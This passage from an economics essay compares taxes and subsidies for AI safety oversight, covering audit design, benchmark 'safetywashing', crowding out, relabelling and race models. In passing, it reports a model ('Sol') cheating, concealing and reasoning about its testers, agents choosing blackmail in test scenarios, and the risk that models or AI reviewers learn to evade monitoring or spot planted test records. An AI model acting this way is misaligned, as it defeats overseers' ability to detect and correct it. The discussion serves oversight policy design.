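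Paying for reviewers' hours ties the subsidy more closely to the work, but hours don't measure how carefully someone reviews. In an eight-hour day, a reviewer can skim 480 records of an AI agent's actions at one minute each or read 48 for ten minutes each, and the timesheet will be the same. Before the Hugging Face break-in, one OpenAI team had already seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. Its hours would presumably have qualified for a subsidy, even though the leaders who needed the warning did not grasp it.

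Computing for AI-assisted review leaves the most precise records. A log can show how many hours a processor spent running a monitoring program, but not whether the program would recognize an attack. A developer could collect a larger subsidy by running a larger monitor than it needed or by checking every record five times. This computing is also hard to separate from training. When one AI system grades another's answers, it may catch dangerous ones, but the second system may also learn from the grades to do better work. If a government taxed training and subsidized review, a developer could owe tax or receive a subsidy for the same hour of computing, depending on which purpose it reported.

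The records show how much oversight a developer bought, but little about its quality. An auditor could learn more by watching reviewers at work, but measuring effort would then lose much of the simplicity that made it attractive.

### Two tasks, one of them countable

Paying for oversight that auditors can measure may reduce oversight that can't be measured. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They considered a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A teacher, for example, can prepare pupils for a standard test or encourage their curiosity. If the two tasks compete for the teacher's time, a bonus for test scores increases test preparation partly by reducing the time spent encouraging curiosity. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed salary with no bonus can be best if the teacher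 would put in some effort anyway.

Suppose an AI developer has 100 skilled reviewers and cannot quickly find more. Some read records of what its agents have done, and an auditor can count the records they read. Others investigate strange behavior that fits no existing test, and may work for a month without finding anything. On either task, *x* reviewers prevent 10√*x* million dollars of expected harm a year. The team prevents the most harm, about $141 million a year, with 50 reviewers on each task. A developer that bears a ninth of the harm will choose this division without any subsidy, because it undervalues both tasks equally.

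Now the government offers the developer $100,000 a year for each reviewer who reads records. The developer moves 38 people from investigations to reading, leaving 12 investigators and 88 readers. The team then prevents only $128 million of harm. The government has paid $8.8 million and made the public nearly $13 million worse off. The auditor would report a 76 percent increase in the number of reviewers reading records.

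The damage in this example comes from the task the measure leaves out. Researchers often cite Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, but here nobody has cheated and the measure is as accurate as ever, since the 88 readers really are reading.

The damage also depends on the shortage of reviewers. If the developer could hire as many as it wanted at the going wage, it would keep its 50 investigators and add more readers, and the subsidy would do some good. A large developer can probably find money and computing more easily than people who can recognize a new kind of danger, so the subsidy is likely to do the most damage when it diverts skilled staff.

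The government could avoid drawing people away from investigations by paying the same amount for every reviewer, whatever the task. It would then have to trust the developer's claim that a reviewer who had found nothing for a month had been looking. Holmström and Milgrom's other solution, weak incentives or none, relies on the worker's own motivation. That may be reasonable for a teacher, but a developer that bears a hundredth of the harm has very little motivation of its own.

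### When safety scores measure something else

A government could try to pay for safer systems instead of more effort, using scores on standard tests. But a system may score better because it is more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the results of many ordinary tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge, into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. They then checked whether models with higher capability scores also did better on safety tests. The table shows some of the correlations. A higher score on each safety test means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

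| Test | What it covers | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

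For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5 percent between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests. A government that paid for better scores on ETHICS would therefore mostly be paying developers to build more capable models, which they were going to do anyway. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress on safety.

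QuALITY and GPQA matter especially for an oversight subsidy because researchers use them to study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. This research can be useful despite the benchmarks' high correlations, because a researcher can give the same model to two groups of supervisors, offer a new method to only one group, and compare the results. But a developer's GPQA score alone does not measure how well anyone supervised its model.

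In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested AI models from 2024 and 2025, mostly as agents. In their original group of about 20 models, those with more knowledge were better at completing customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but somewhat more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety). The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when Wang and colleagues extended the group to 40 models. So capability does not reliably improve safety scores, and a relationship found in a small group of models may not last long enough to base a payment on.

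Safety rankings also depend on the choice of test. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on three safety tests and got three different rankings. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, came first on a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but last at recognizing harmless records as harmless, getting only 4 percent right. The harmful-task test counts a failed attempt as safe, so a payment based on it could reward developers whose models are simply less capable.

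Their most striking result concerns R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell safe from unsafe records of agents' behavior. About 53 percent of the 571 records are unsafe. The official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A one-line program that answers "unsafe" every time catches all the unsafe records, and 53 percent of its warnings are correct. Its F1 is 0.69, higher than that of five of the 21 models tested. If a government paid subsidies based on this score, a developer could therefore earn more by submitting that program than by submitting one of those five models.

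Some evidence favors paying by results. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of failures in AI agents, reports that training aimed at safety made agents much less vulnerable than gains in general capability would predict. Developers can evidently improve some safety scores by working on safety. A government could reward that work by paying for the points a model scores above others of similar capability. Suppose a developer's last model scored 50 on a safety test and its new one scores 78, but models as capable as the new one usually score 70. The government would then pay for 8 points instead of 28.

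### Paying for results

An auditor can test a developer's oversight by secretly planting failures for it to catch. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. Suppose an auditor slips 100 records of dangerous behavior into 100,000 harmless ones. The government pays $10,000 for each planted record that the reviewers catch and deducts $100 for each false alarm. A team that catches 80 and raises 500 false alarms earns $750,000. A program that flags everything catches all 100 but loses $9 million. The developer can decide whether people, software or both would do the job best.

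Oversight is easier to measure than risk because auditors can test it repeatedly. An auditor can stage a hundred failures and count how many the reviewers catch, but can't stage catastrophes to see how many a developer would cause. If the reviewers catch 80 of the hundred failures, their true success rate on failures of that kind is probably between 71 and 87 percent. That is precise enough to base a payment on, and much more precise than METR's estimates of Sol's time horizon.

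A high catch rate does not by itself measure how much harm is prevented. Yu and colleagues show that raw rates can mislead. The model Claude 3 Haiku refused 98 percent of test requests about self-harm and 85 percent of those for sexual content, but in a sample of real conversations, requests for sexual content were more than a hundred times as common. On those figures, the model would answer about 11 requests about self-harm and about 9,000 for sexual content in every million conversations. No comparable record exists of how often people attempt misuse that could cause a catastrophe, so a payment for each failure caught would have to rest partly on judgment.

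It would be a mistake for a government to count real incidents instead of planted ones and pay developers more for having fewer. METR was reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had found cheating and concealment by Sol and that the company had reported them. If later models showed far fewer such problems, METR could become more concerned, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. The payments would reward developers whose models avoided detection, and would also give developers a reason to stop looking for problems.

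Bornstein and Bedi suggest that a developer leave a deposit with the government and get it back with interest if its model has caused no safety problems after a set time. The government would already hold the money, so the developer could not avoid the penalty by going bankrupt. But like other charges after the event, a deposit gives the developer little reason to prevent damage far larger than the sum at stake. Making the developer forfeit the deposit for smaller incidents would strengthen the incentive for safety, but it would also increase the temptation to hide those incidents.

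Someone independent has to check whatever results a government pays for. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to rely on the exercise as formal oversight. It also says that testing before release cannot show whether a model has merely become better at evading the developer's monitoring, because finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. An auditor who planted failures would need the same access, backed by law. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends recording who carried out each evaluation, what access they had, how they dealt with conflicts of interest and what evidence others can inspect. Such a record would be useful for a subsidy too, since a developer could otherwise choose a lenient auditor and collect the payment.

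Safety effort keeps some of its advantage over risk even when quality matters, because mistakes in paying for it usually only waste money and leave some work neglected, while a mistake in measuring risk can make a tax many times too large or too small. The best arrangement is probably a moderate subsidy on a broad range of oversight costs, with a bonus for catching planted failures. But an auditor can plant only failures that somebody knows how to produce. METR found that Sol often reasoned about how testers were evaluating it, and an AI reviewer that did the same might learn to recognize the planted records and be careful only with those. The quality of oversight is about as hard to measure as the risk itself for deception that nobody can yet stage or recognize.

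## Would a subsidy buy safety that developers would not have paid for anyway?

Even if a government could measure exactly how much oversight a developer had bought, it would not know how much the developer would have bought without a subsidy. Additionality is the share of subsidized spending that would not otherwise have happened. Nobody can observe it directly, because a developer can't both receive a subsidy and go without it in the same year.

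### What developers already spend

In August 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work without a subsidy. If each costs the company $1 million a year in pay and computing, a 25 percent credit covering the work would have cost the government $37.5 million a year. That money would have enriched Anthropic's shareholders without changing the work the engineers did. This is the simplest kind of crowding out, in which public money replaces private money that a company would have spent anyway.

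OpenAI's record suggests more room for a subsidy. It promised 20 percent of its computing to its "superalignment" team, which studied severe risks from AI. According to Haykel, OpenAI announced the team in 2023 and disbanded it less than a year later, and both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing for its research.

Arbel's claim that the team received only 1 or 2 percent is second-hand, and he doesn't say what total the percentage refers to. The promise covered computing secured "to date", so the team's share of a growing total would have fallen even if OpenAI had kept its promise. If the company's computing had tripled, for example, the promised amount would have been just under 7 percent of the new total, which is still more than three times what Arbel says the team got.

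A safety team that wants more computing than it receives is a good candidate for a subsidy, but a 25 percent credit might not have been enough. Suppose an hour on a processor costs $2 and would earn $4 if the company used it to serve customers. If the company gives the hour to the safety team instead, it loses $4 in revenue, and the credit on the $2 cost returns only 50 cents.

Sometimes a lack of time limits safety testing. Haykel cites reports that OpenAI rushed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model in 2024 to stay ahead of competitors. An internal analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded the company's own standard for harmful persuasion. A subsidy that made the tests cheaper would not have given the testers more time.

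None of these figures comes from audited accounts. A government introducing a credit would therefore not know how much safety work developers were already paying for, and could easily mistake that work for a response to the credit.

### When a rival's research is free

Public money can also crowd out private spending because safety research is a public good. If the government pays one laboratory to find and publish a better way to detect deception, other developers may cut their own research on the problem.

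Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, analyzed a general version of this problem, in which each person decides how much to give to a public good, taking everyone else's gifts as fixed. They showed that a small redistribution of wealth among the contributors leaves total giving unchanged. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, explain that the same logic applies to public spending. If the government takes a dollar from contributors in lump-sum taxes and spends it on the public good, the contributors give a dollar less.

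Suppose a contributor has income *w* and other people give *G* to a public good. The contributor in effect divides *w + G* between private consumption and the good. If the government takes *t* from the contributor in tax and spends it on the good, the contributor's income falls to *w − t*, but the amount coming from others rises to *G + t*. The sum is unchanged, so the contributor wants the same total spent on the good and gives *t* less. For example, someone who had planned to give $100 to a park, and now has to pay a $30 park tax, gives $70.

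The result fails if the government taxes people who gave nothing or gave less than the tax, because they can't cut their gifts by the full amount. It also fails if the policy changes the prices of other goods, or if people enjoy giving for its own sake, which economists call a "warm glow". Barbieri and Malueg add that when contributors have private information, crowding out can be less than, equal to or more than one-for-one. Developers know little about one another's safety budgets, so a grant could in principle reduce total spending on safety.

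In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* (1993), James Andreoni tested the theory on 108 economics students. In each round, three students received seven tokens each and decided how many to put into a common fund. A purely self-interested student would give three tokens if the other two did the same, and each would earn 61 cents. If all three gave six, each would earn $1.09. In some groups, Andreoni imposed a "tax" by putting two of each student's tokens into the fund automatically. The theory predicts that taxed students will voluntarily give two fewer tokens, leaving the total unchanged.

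The students gave about 1.4 fewer, so the tax displaced voluntary giving equal to 71.5 percent of the amount it raised. In the last round with each set of partners, when students had no reason to build goodwill, crowding out rose to 84 percent. Earlier estimates from real charities and public radio, which Andreoni cites, ranged from 5 to 28 percent. A company setting a research budget is probably less motivated by the satisfaction of giving than a listener donating to a radio station, although it may value the reputation it gains from its own safety research.

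### Grants and credits for shared research

Most of the money for an AI safety grant would come from taxpayers who fund no safety research, so the result that public funding displaces private funding one for one would not strictly apply. The grant could still displace a company's own safety spending, however. A household that gets a free park may spend some of the money it saves on improving the park, but a profit-maximizing company funds research only until the last dollar returns a dollar, no matter who paid for the rest.

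Suppose *R* billion dollars of research into detecting deception is worth 2√*R* billion to the largest developer. That developer will fund $1 billion of research on its own. Its rivals benefit less from each dollar and pay nothing. If the government gives a university $400 million for the same research, the developer cuts its spending to $600 million and the total doesn't change. If the government gives $1.5 billion, the developer stops paying, so two thirds of the grant replaces private money and the total rises by only $500 million.

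A 25 percent credit works better because it makes the developer's next dollar of research cheaper. In this example, the developer raises its spending to about $1.8 billion. The credit costs the government about $440 million and adds nearly $780 million of research.

The advantage disappears if the government pays for the credit out of a fixed research budget. *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (University of Pisa lecture notes, 2017) shows that such a subsidy has no effect in the basic model. When a developer spends another dollar, it gets 25 cents back, but the government spends 25 cents less on its own research. The developer pays 75 cents and total research rises by 75 cents, so each extra dollar of research still costs the developer a dollar. A government that wants the credit to increase safety research should therefore not fund it from research grants.

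Grants also do better when they pay for work that developers avoid, such as research that might show their products to be unsafe. Published research can encourage rivals to do more of their own if it makes that research more productive. But a subsidy for everyday oversight gives rivals little to free-ride on, and its main risk is paying for reviewers whom the developer would have hired anyway.

### Coming to depend on the government

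A subsidy that ends can also leave a safety team with less money than it had before the subsidy began. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on safety research. The government adds $60 million, and the company cuts its own contribution to $70 million, so the team has $130 million. If Congress later ends the program and the company doesn't restore its old budget, the team is left with $70 million.

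Public money might instead protect a safety team, since a company would hesitate to disband one that brought in $60 million a year. But this works only if the company must keep the team to receive the money. An ordinary tax credit lowers the company's tax bill, and the company can spend the savings on anything.

The credit proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation would expire after ten years. Arbel hopes that incentives will change the culture of AI companies, but he relies on prestige to make the change last. He writes in AI Frontiers that the effects of competition for status tend to persist after a program ends, "unlike with tax credits".

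### The British research credit

A voluntary safety program can look more effective than it is because safe workplaces are more likely to join. Arbel cites an American workplace safety program whose participants have injury rates about 50 percent below their industries' averages, but workplaces that were already safe would have had fewer injuries even without the program. A better test is to compare otherwise similar companies that can and cannot get the subsidy.

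Nobody appears to have run such a test on tax credits for AI safety. The nearest evidence concerns ordinary research, and some of the best comes from *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (2023), by Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues. They used a change in the size limit for Britain's more generous research tax relief. From 2008, companies just under the new limit of €86 million qualified, while otherwise similar companies just over it did not.

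Before the change, companies on the two sides of the limit filed similar numbers of patents. Afterwards, companies just below the limit filed roughly 5 percent more, according to the American Economic Association. Research spending rose too, and the effects lasted up to seven years. Companies working on similar technologies also became more innovative, which suggests that subsidized research did more to help other companies' work than to replace it.

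In an earlier version, *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?* (2016), Dechezleprêtre and colleagues estimated that a 1 percent fall in the after-tax cost of research increased research by about 2.6 percent, and that British business research would have been around 10 percent lower in 2006–11 without the tax relief. The table shows how the effect of a 25 percent credit on all safety spending depends on this sensitivity to price, assuming that the developer spent $100 million on safety before the credit was introduced.

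| Increase in spending when cost falls by 1% | Spending with the credit | Cost of the credit | Added spending per dollar of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 million | $25 million | $0 |
| 0.5% | $115 million | $29 million | $0.54 |
| 1% | $133 million | $33 million | $1.00 |
| 2.6% | $211 million | $53 million | $2.11 |

The British figure is probably much too high for the largest AI developers. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that the large effects came from companies short of cash. Tax relief can let such a company start a promising project that it couldn't otherwise finance. A small company that sells tests of AI systems might respond in the same way, but a developer with tens of billions of dollars in revenue can already pay for another safety team.

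In the earlier example of a developer that bears a ninth of the expected harm, a 25 percent credit on oversight bought less than 70 cents of additional oversight per dollar. But it cost about $1.6 billion and reduced expected harm by about $8 billion. A subsidy can therefore be worthwhile even if much of the money goes to work the developer had already planned, as long as the additional work is effective. The government would still have to raise the $1.6 billion, and more of it would go to shareholders than under a better-targeted subsidy.

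Rewards for successful products may have even less effect on research budgets. Some European countries have an "IP box", a lower tax rate on income from patents and other intellectual property. *The Innovation Trade-off of IP Box Regimes* (Hu, Song and Wilson, 2026) found no associated change in research spending. Arbel's proposed credit for customers who buy certified AI services would also reward developers only after they had a product to sell, and would reward existing products as well as new ones.

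### Relabelling in China

Some of the additional spending that companies report may not be real. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021), Chen, Liu and colleagues studied a program that cuts a company's profit tax from the standard 25 percent to 15 percent if it spends a large enough share of its revenue on research. Since 2008, the required share has been 6 percent for small companies, 4 percent for medium-sized ones and 3 percent for large ones.

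A large company with 1 billion yuan in sales, 100 million yuan in profit and 25 million yuan in research spending would be 5 million yuan short of the threshold. Reporting another 5 million yuan of research would cut its tax bill by about 10 million yuan. The company would gain even if that research were useless, and would gain more by relabeling 5 million yuan of office expenses as research.

Chen and colleagues examined tax records from about 300,000 manufacturers a year. Many companies reported research just at the threshold for their size. Large foreign-owned companies had low tax rates before 2008 and began to cluster at 3 percent only after losing those rates. Chen and colleagues estimated that, among companies close enough to their threshold to respond, the program increased reported research in 2011 by about 25 percent for large companies, 17 percent for medium-sized ones and 10 percent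 for small ones.

Chinese accounts list research under administrative expenses, alongside items such as managers' travel and office equipment. Chen and colleagues found that these other expenses dropped suddenly at the thresholds. Among large companies, the drop equaled 0.8 percent of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. Using a model of how companies choose between real research and relabelling, Chen and colleagues estimated that 24.2 percent of reported research spending was relabelled.

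Relabelling at a similar rate would greatly reduce the additional safety work that a credit buys. Suppose a developer spent $400 million on safety before a 25 percent credit and reports $600 million afterwards. The reported increase is $200 million, and the credit costs the government $150 million. If 24.2 percent of the reported total is relabelled, the developer really spends about $455 million on safety. The credit has then bought about $55 million of additional safety work, or about 37 cents' worth for each dollar of credit.

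Relabelling could be less common under a safety credit than under the Chinese program, because a proportional credit has no threshold at which a few extra dollars bring a large reward. But Chen and colleagues argue that relabelling is easier under an ordinary credit because tax officials must divide their attention among many claimants. That should matter less for AI, where only a handful of companies develop the most advanced systems.

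The greater difficulty is that safety research and other AI research look alike. A Chinese auditor can at least ask whether a plane ticket was for research. If an engineer spent a week making a model follow instructions more reliably, an American auditor would have to decide whether that was safety work or product work, and the salary and computing bill would look the same either way.

### What happened to the orphan drug credit

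Arbel models a safety credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which shows both what such a policy can achieve and how companies can exploit it. He writes that regulators approved hundreds of drugs for rare diseases in the decades after the law passed. He credits the law with creating a category of treatment that drug companies had mostly abandoned.

The tax credit was only part of the reason for this. It covered half the cost of clinical tests until Congress cut the share to a quarter in 2017. The law also gave each company seven years in which regulators would not approve a rival's version of its drug for the same rare disease. This protection can be worth far more than the credit. Arbel's safety proposals include no close equivalent, and he would even require the inventor of a safety method to license it to rivals.

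The law defines a rare disease mainly as one that affects fewer than 200,000 Americans. Companies have qualified with drugs that were far from neglected, either by applying for a narrow subgroup of patients or by testing an existing bestseller on a rare condition. Kaiser Health News reported in 2017 that more than 70 orphan drugs had first won approval for the mass market. One was the arthritis drug Humira, then the world's best-selling medicine, which gained orphan status for a form of arthritis in children.

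Children with the disease needed a tested treatment, and the credit covered only tests for the rare condition, so this was not simply fraud. But the maker of the world's best-selling medicine could have paid for those tests itself, so it is doubtful that the public bought much additional research.

Orphan status also became more valuable as Congress attached other benefits to it. In 2025, after lobbying by drug companies, Congress widened orphan drugs' exemption from Medicare price negotiations. A certificate for safe AI could also become more valuable if lawmakers later used it to decide who qualified for government contracts or lighter regulation. Companies would then have more reason to fight over the definition than the original credit gave them.

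Drug regulators could check a patient count, and successful research ended in an approved medicine. Narotzki, who reviewed an early draft of Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's article, notes that AI safety has no such clear endpoint. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would start with broad categories of spending that auditors can verify, then refine those categories over time. They argue that waiting for perfect measures would favor research into more powerful systems.

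### Who decides what counts as safety

Broad categories, such as the eight kinds of research listed by Americans for Responsible Innovation, are easier to write into law but also easier for recipients to exploit. According to Haykel, tax officials would work out the exact definitions in consultation with other agencies. Developers would have a strong incentive to influence the result. If one more category covered $400 million of a developer's existing work, a 25 percent credit would be worth another $100 million a year to it. Spread over 150 million taxpayers, the cost would be 67 cents each, so few of them would write to Congress to object.

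This is how subsidy capture usually works, and companies can do it without making false claims. In their early draft, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel presented tax incentives partly as an alternative to regulation, which industry can weaken by lobbying. But Narotzki reports that they also expected companies to lobby for weaker standards and exploit loopholes in the tax code. Tax officials might not know enough about AI to resist a plausible argument for a wider definition.

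The hardest cases involve research that improves both safety and capability. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI systems follow human intentions, but it also helped make chatbots useful enough to sell. A developer could honestly claim a safety credit for this research, even though it would have done most of it anyway for commercial reasons.

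Such research can even increase total risk. If a new method cuts expected harm per unit of scale by 10 percent but makes the system so useful that the developer builds 15 percent more, total expected harm rises by 3.5 percent. A credit that excluded all research with a commercial use would exclude some of the best safety research. Paying a lower rate for research with an obvious commercial use might be a reasonable compromise, though it would give companies another boundary to dispute.

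### Whether a modest credit is worth gaming

Arbel takes seriously the problem of telling safety research from capability research, and says he and Eyal-Cohen designed audits to deal with it. But he doubts that companies would devise elaborate schemes to divert modest safety subsidies into capability research. He argues that they already have strong reasons to fund capability research, and that a scandal would damage their reputations.

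Safety subsidies diverted to other work would probably not do much to speed up AI development, because a company already spending billions on more powerful systems doesn't need a safety credit to continue. But the company can profit from the credit without changing its research, just by describing some of its existing work as safety.

Suppose a developer has $1 billion of research that it could plausibly describe as safety work or as something else. Claiming it all as safety earns a credit of $250 million. American tax law commonly adds a 20 percent penalty when a company understates its tax through negligence. At that rate, if auditors reject the claim, the developer repays the $250 million and owes another $50 million. On average, it still gains from making the claim unless the chance of rejection is above 83 percent.

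Lowering the credit to 5 percent cuts the possible gain to $50 million and the penalty to $10 million, so the claim remains profitable up to the same 83 percent chance of rejection. Arbel's point about reputation changes this result. If a rejected claim also costs the developer $100 million in lost business, the claim stops being profitable at about a 63 percent chance of rejection with the 25 percent credit, and at about 31 percent with the 5 percent credit. A modest credit is therefore harder to exploit if dishonest claims cause a scandal, but a dispute over whether reliability research counts as safety probably wouldn't cause one.

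A credit too small to make developers relabel existing projects as safety work may also be too small to make them do more safety work, because relabelling takes only some paperwork, while moving 150 engineers means giving up whatever they would otherwise have built. China's research incentive was strong enough to cause both relabelling and new research, and Chen and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of the reported research was real.

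### Capturing a tax

Companies can capture a tax as well, by persuading lawmakers to exempt them or to set the threshold just high enough that they avoid the tax. Sweden introduced a carbon tax in 1991 and two years later cut manufacturers' rate to a quarter of the standard one, largely because they competed with companies abroad. AI developers could make the same argument about foreign rivals. They could also ask for exemptions for military work, scientific research or models they never sell, like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

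Developers would gain more from weakening a tax on catastrophic risk than from widening a safety credit. The smallest tax in the earlier table was $34 billion on a single system. Persuading Congress to cut it by a tenth would save the developer $3.4 billion, while adding a category of subsidized research could bring it $100 million a year. A developer might spend up to those sums on lawyers and lobbyists, so the tax could attract far more lobbying than the credit.

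A captured subsidy wastes public money and may not improve safety. A captured tax still raises revenue from the companies that pay it, but it gives exempt companies no reason to reduce their risk, and they may take business from those that pay. The harm is greatest if the exemption covers the most dangerous systems, as an exemption for military work might well do.

### Safeguards that would help

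Paying only for work above a baseline is the most direct way to avoid subsidizing existing work. France changed its research credit in 2008 to depend only on a company's total research. *Impact of research tax credit on R&D and innovation* (Bozio, Irac and Py, 2014) reports that many more companies then applied and that the cost rose substantially. But a credit based on growth over the previous year barely rewards lasting increases, as the earlier calculation showed. It also rewards growth that would have happened anyway in a rapidly expanding industry.

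A baseline set as a share of all research would deal better with that growth. Suppose a developer spends $100 million of its $5 billion research budget on safety this year, and $180 million of a $10 billion budget next year. Its safety spending rises by 80 percent, but its safety share falls from 2 percent to 1.8 percent. If the government paid a 25 percent credit only on safety spending above 2 percent of the research budget, the developer would receive nothing next year unless it spent more than $200 million on safety. For a developer already above the baseline, each additional $1 billion of capability research would raise the baseline by $20 million and reduce the credit by $5 million, which amounts to a 0.5 percent tax on capability research. Developers could still relabel research to raise their safety share.

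Audits would have to examine the work itself. In China, tax records of transactions between companies made it hard to invent expenses, but not to put real expenses under the wrong heading. Chen and colleagues detected relabelling across thousands of companies by looking for a fall in other expenses. They acknowledge that some of the fall could reflect money that companies had really moved into research. An AI safety credit would be meant to produce a real shift of this kind. If a developer's accounts show $300 million less for capability research and $300 million more for safety, the developer may have moved the money into safety work or only relabelled its capability research.

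To find out whether a developer had relabelled a project to claim the subsidy, auditors would need to interview engineers, read project records and check what the computing was for. With only a few developers to examine, they could do this thoroughly. But the government would have to hire auditors with enough technical knowledge to recognize a relabelled project, and they could earn more working for the developers.

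Requiring companies to publish subsidized research would help too. Haykel presents this mainly as a way to benefit other researchers and let outsiders judge whether the credit is producing meaningful work. It would also discourage companies from claiming the credit for their most valuable capability research. A developer would be unlikely to reveal a training method worth $500 million to its business in return for a $25 million credit. Letting companies redact freely would weaken this protection, but strict limits on redaction would exclude security research that is too dangerous to publish. A published paper also can't show whether the research cost $2 million or the $20 million that the company claimed, or whether the company would have done it anyway.

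Recapture, or taking back a subsidy, would be a weak penalty for accidents. A developer that had collected $500 million and saw a 5 percent chance of a serious failure would expect to lose only $25 million, and it would have a reason to hide the failure. Recapture would work better against false claims and broken promises, because auditors can check those without waiting for an accident. If the government had paid OpenAI in advance for the computing that OpenAI promised its superalignment team, then by Arbel's figures the government could have demanded much of the money back. It would be simpler to pay only after the team had used the computing.

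## How does competition between developers change the comparison?

A developer that delays a release for another month of tests gives its rivals a month to get ahead. Suppose two evenly matched developers are racing for a market worth $100 billion to the winner. The tests would cost one of them $200 million and reduce the expected harm to other people by $8 billion. But the delay would cut its chance of winning from 50 percent to 45 percent, which would cost it another $5 billion on average.

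A subsidy of eight ninths would cover $178 million of the testing bill but none of the $5 billion the developer would lose by falling behind, so the developer would skip the tests. Under an ex-ante tax on expected harm, it would run them, because they would cut its tax by $8 billion. If both developers ran the tests, neither would fall behind, and each would lose only the $200 million spent on testing. The government could instead offer each developer $5 billion to accept the delay, but if both accepted, it would pay $10 billion for losses that neither suffered.

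A race also gives a developer less reason to be careful, because a careless rival could cause a catastrophe that harms it anyway. Economists have modeled both problems, mostly in 2026. Few of their models include a tax or a subsidy, but the results are still relevant to choosing between them.

### Making computing more expensive

The most direct analysis is *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, in which Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager study how changes in the price of computing affect safety. They discuss subsidies explicitly, and a tax on computing would work like the price increase they study.

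Each developer buys computing at a price *r* and divides it between performance (*x*) and safety (*y*). Its performance is *p = Bxᵝ*, and its safety is *s = Ayᵅ/pᶿ*. Here *s* is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so *s* = 9 means a 90 percent chance. The exponents *α* and *β* describe how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing, and *θ* describes how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. A developer's expected payoff is

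*u = σq − (1 − σ)d − r(x + y)*

where *q* is its chance of winning, equal to its share of total performance, and *σ* is the chance that no developer causes a disaster. The winner gets 1 if there is no disaster. If there is one, every developer loses *d*, whoever caused it.

For identical developers, more expensive computing makes a disaster less likely only if *θ* is greater than *α/β*. Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, and cheaper computing leads each developer to buy four times as much for both safety and performance, which doubles performance. If *θ* is 0.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 41 percent, because the additional safety work more than offsets the added risk from higher performance. If *θ* is 1.5, the odds fall by 29 percent.

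Jensen and colleagues think safety and performance probably conflict substantially, but nobody has measured *θ* for catastrophic risk. *θ* could even be negative where customers will only buy safe products, as with self-driving cars.

They change the price of all computing at once. Their equations can also show what happens if a government changes the price of only one use. The table gives the chance of disaster with two identical developers, when *α* and *β* are 0.5, *A* is 10, and *B*, *d* and the original price are 1. The levels depend on these arbitrary numbers, so only differences within a column matter.

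| Policy | Chance of disaster if *θ* = 0.5 | Chance of disaster if *θ* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 26.9% | 10.9% |
| All computing costs twice as much | 29.3% | 10.1% |
| All computing costs half as much | 24.5% | 11.6% |
| Only performance computing costs twice as much | 24.5% | 8.6% |
| Only safety computing costs half as much | 22.3% | 9.3% |

A tax on all computing can increase the risk, but a tax on performance computing and a subsidy for safety computing each reduce it in both columns. These two policies have opposite effects on the race. When *θ* is 0.5, the subsidy leads developers to buy 21 percent more computing for performance, because a prize that is more likely to survive is more worth winning, while the tax leads them to buy 45 percent less. Both policies require officials to tell the two uses apart, so developers could relabel performance computing as safety computing,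 as they could under a safety credit.

### Which developer to subsidize

A government might prefer to help one developer win, ideally a careful one. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough discount on computing for a single developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wishes, because the developer's rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. A moderate discount can make a disaster more likely.

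Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning most when the race is close. If two developers are level, a 10 percent improvement raises one developer's chance from 50 to 52.4 percent. If one developer is already nine times as capable as the other, the same improvement raises its chance only from 90 to 90.8 percent. Subsidizing the laggard makes the race closer, so both developers cut corners on safety. When *θ* is fairly high, it is therefore better to subsidize the leader than the laggard, and when *θ* is higher still, it is best to subsidize neither. When *θ* is low, subsidizing the laggard can be better, because a developer that falls far behind may neglect safety to catch up.

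Subsidizing a slightly more careful developer can also backfire, because its rival responds by spending less on safety and the careful developer may be unable to make up the difference. In a web post, *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, Jensen describes cases where a government that must charge one developer more should charge the careful one, because it will sacrifice less safety in response. He suspects this result depends on assuming that even a losing developer keeps competing and can cause a disaster. If only the winner can cause one, and the rival thinks safety is trivially easy, the government should subsidize the careful developer.

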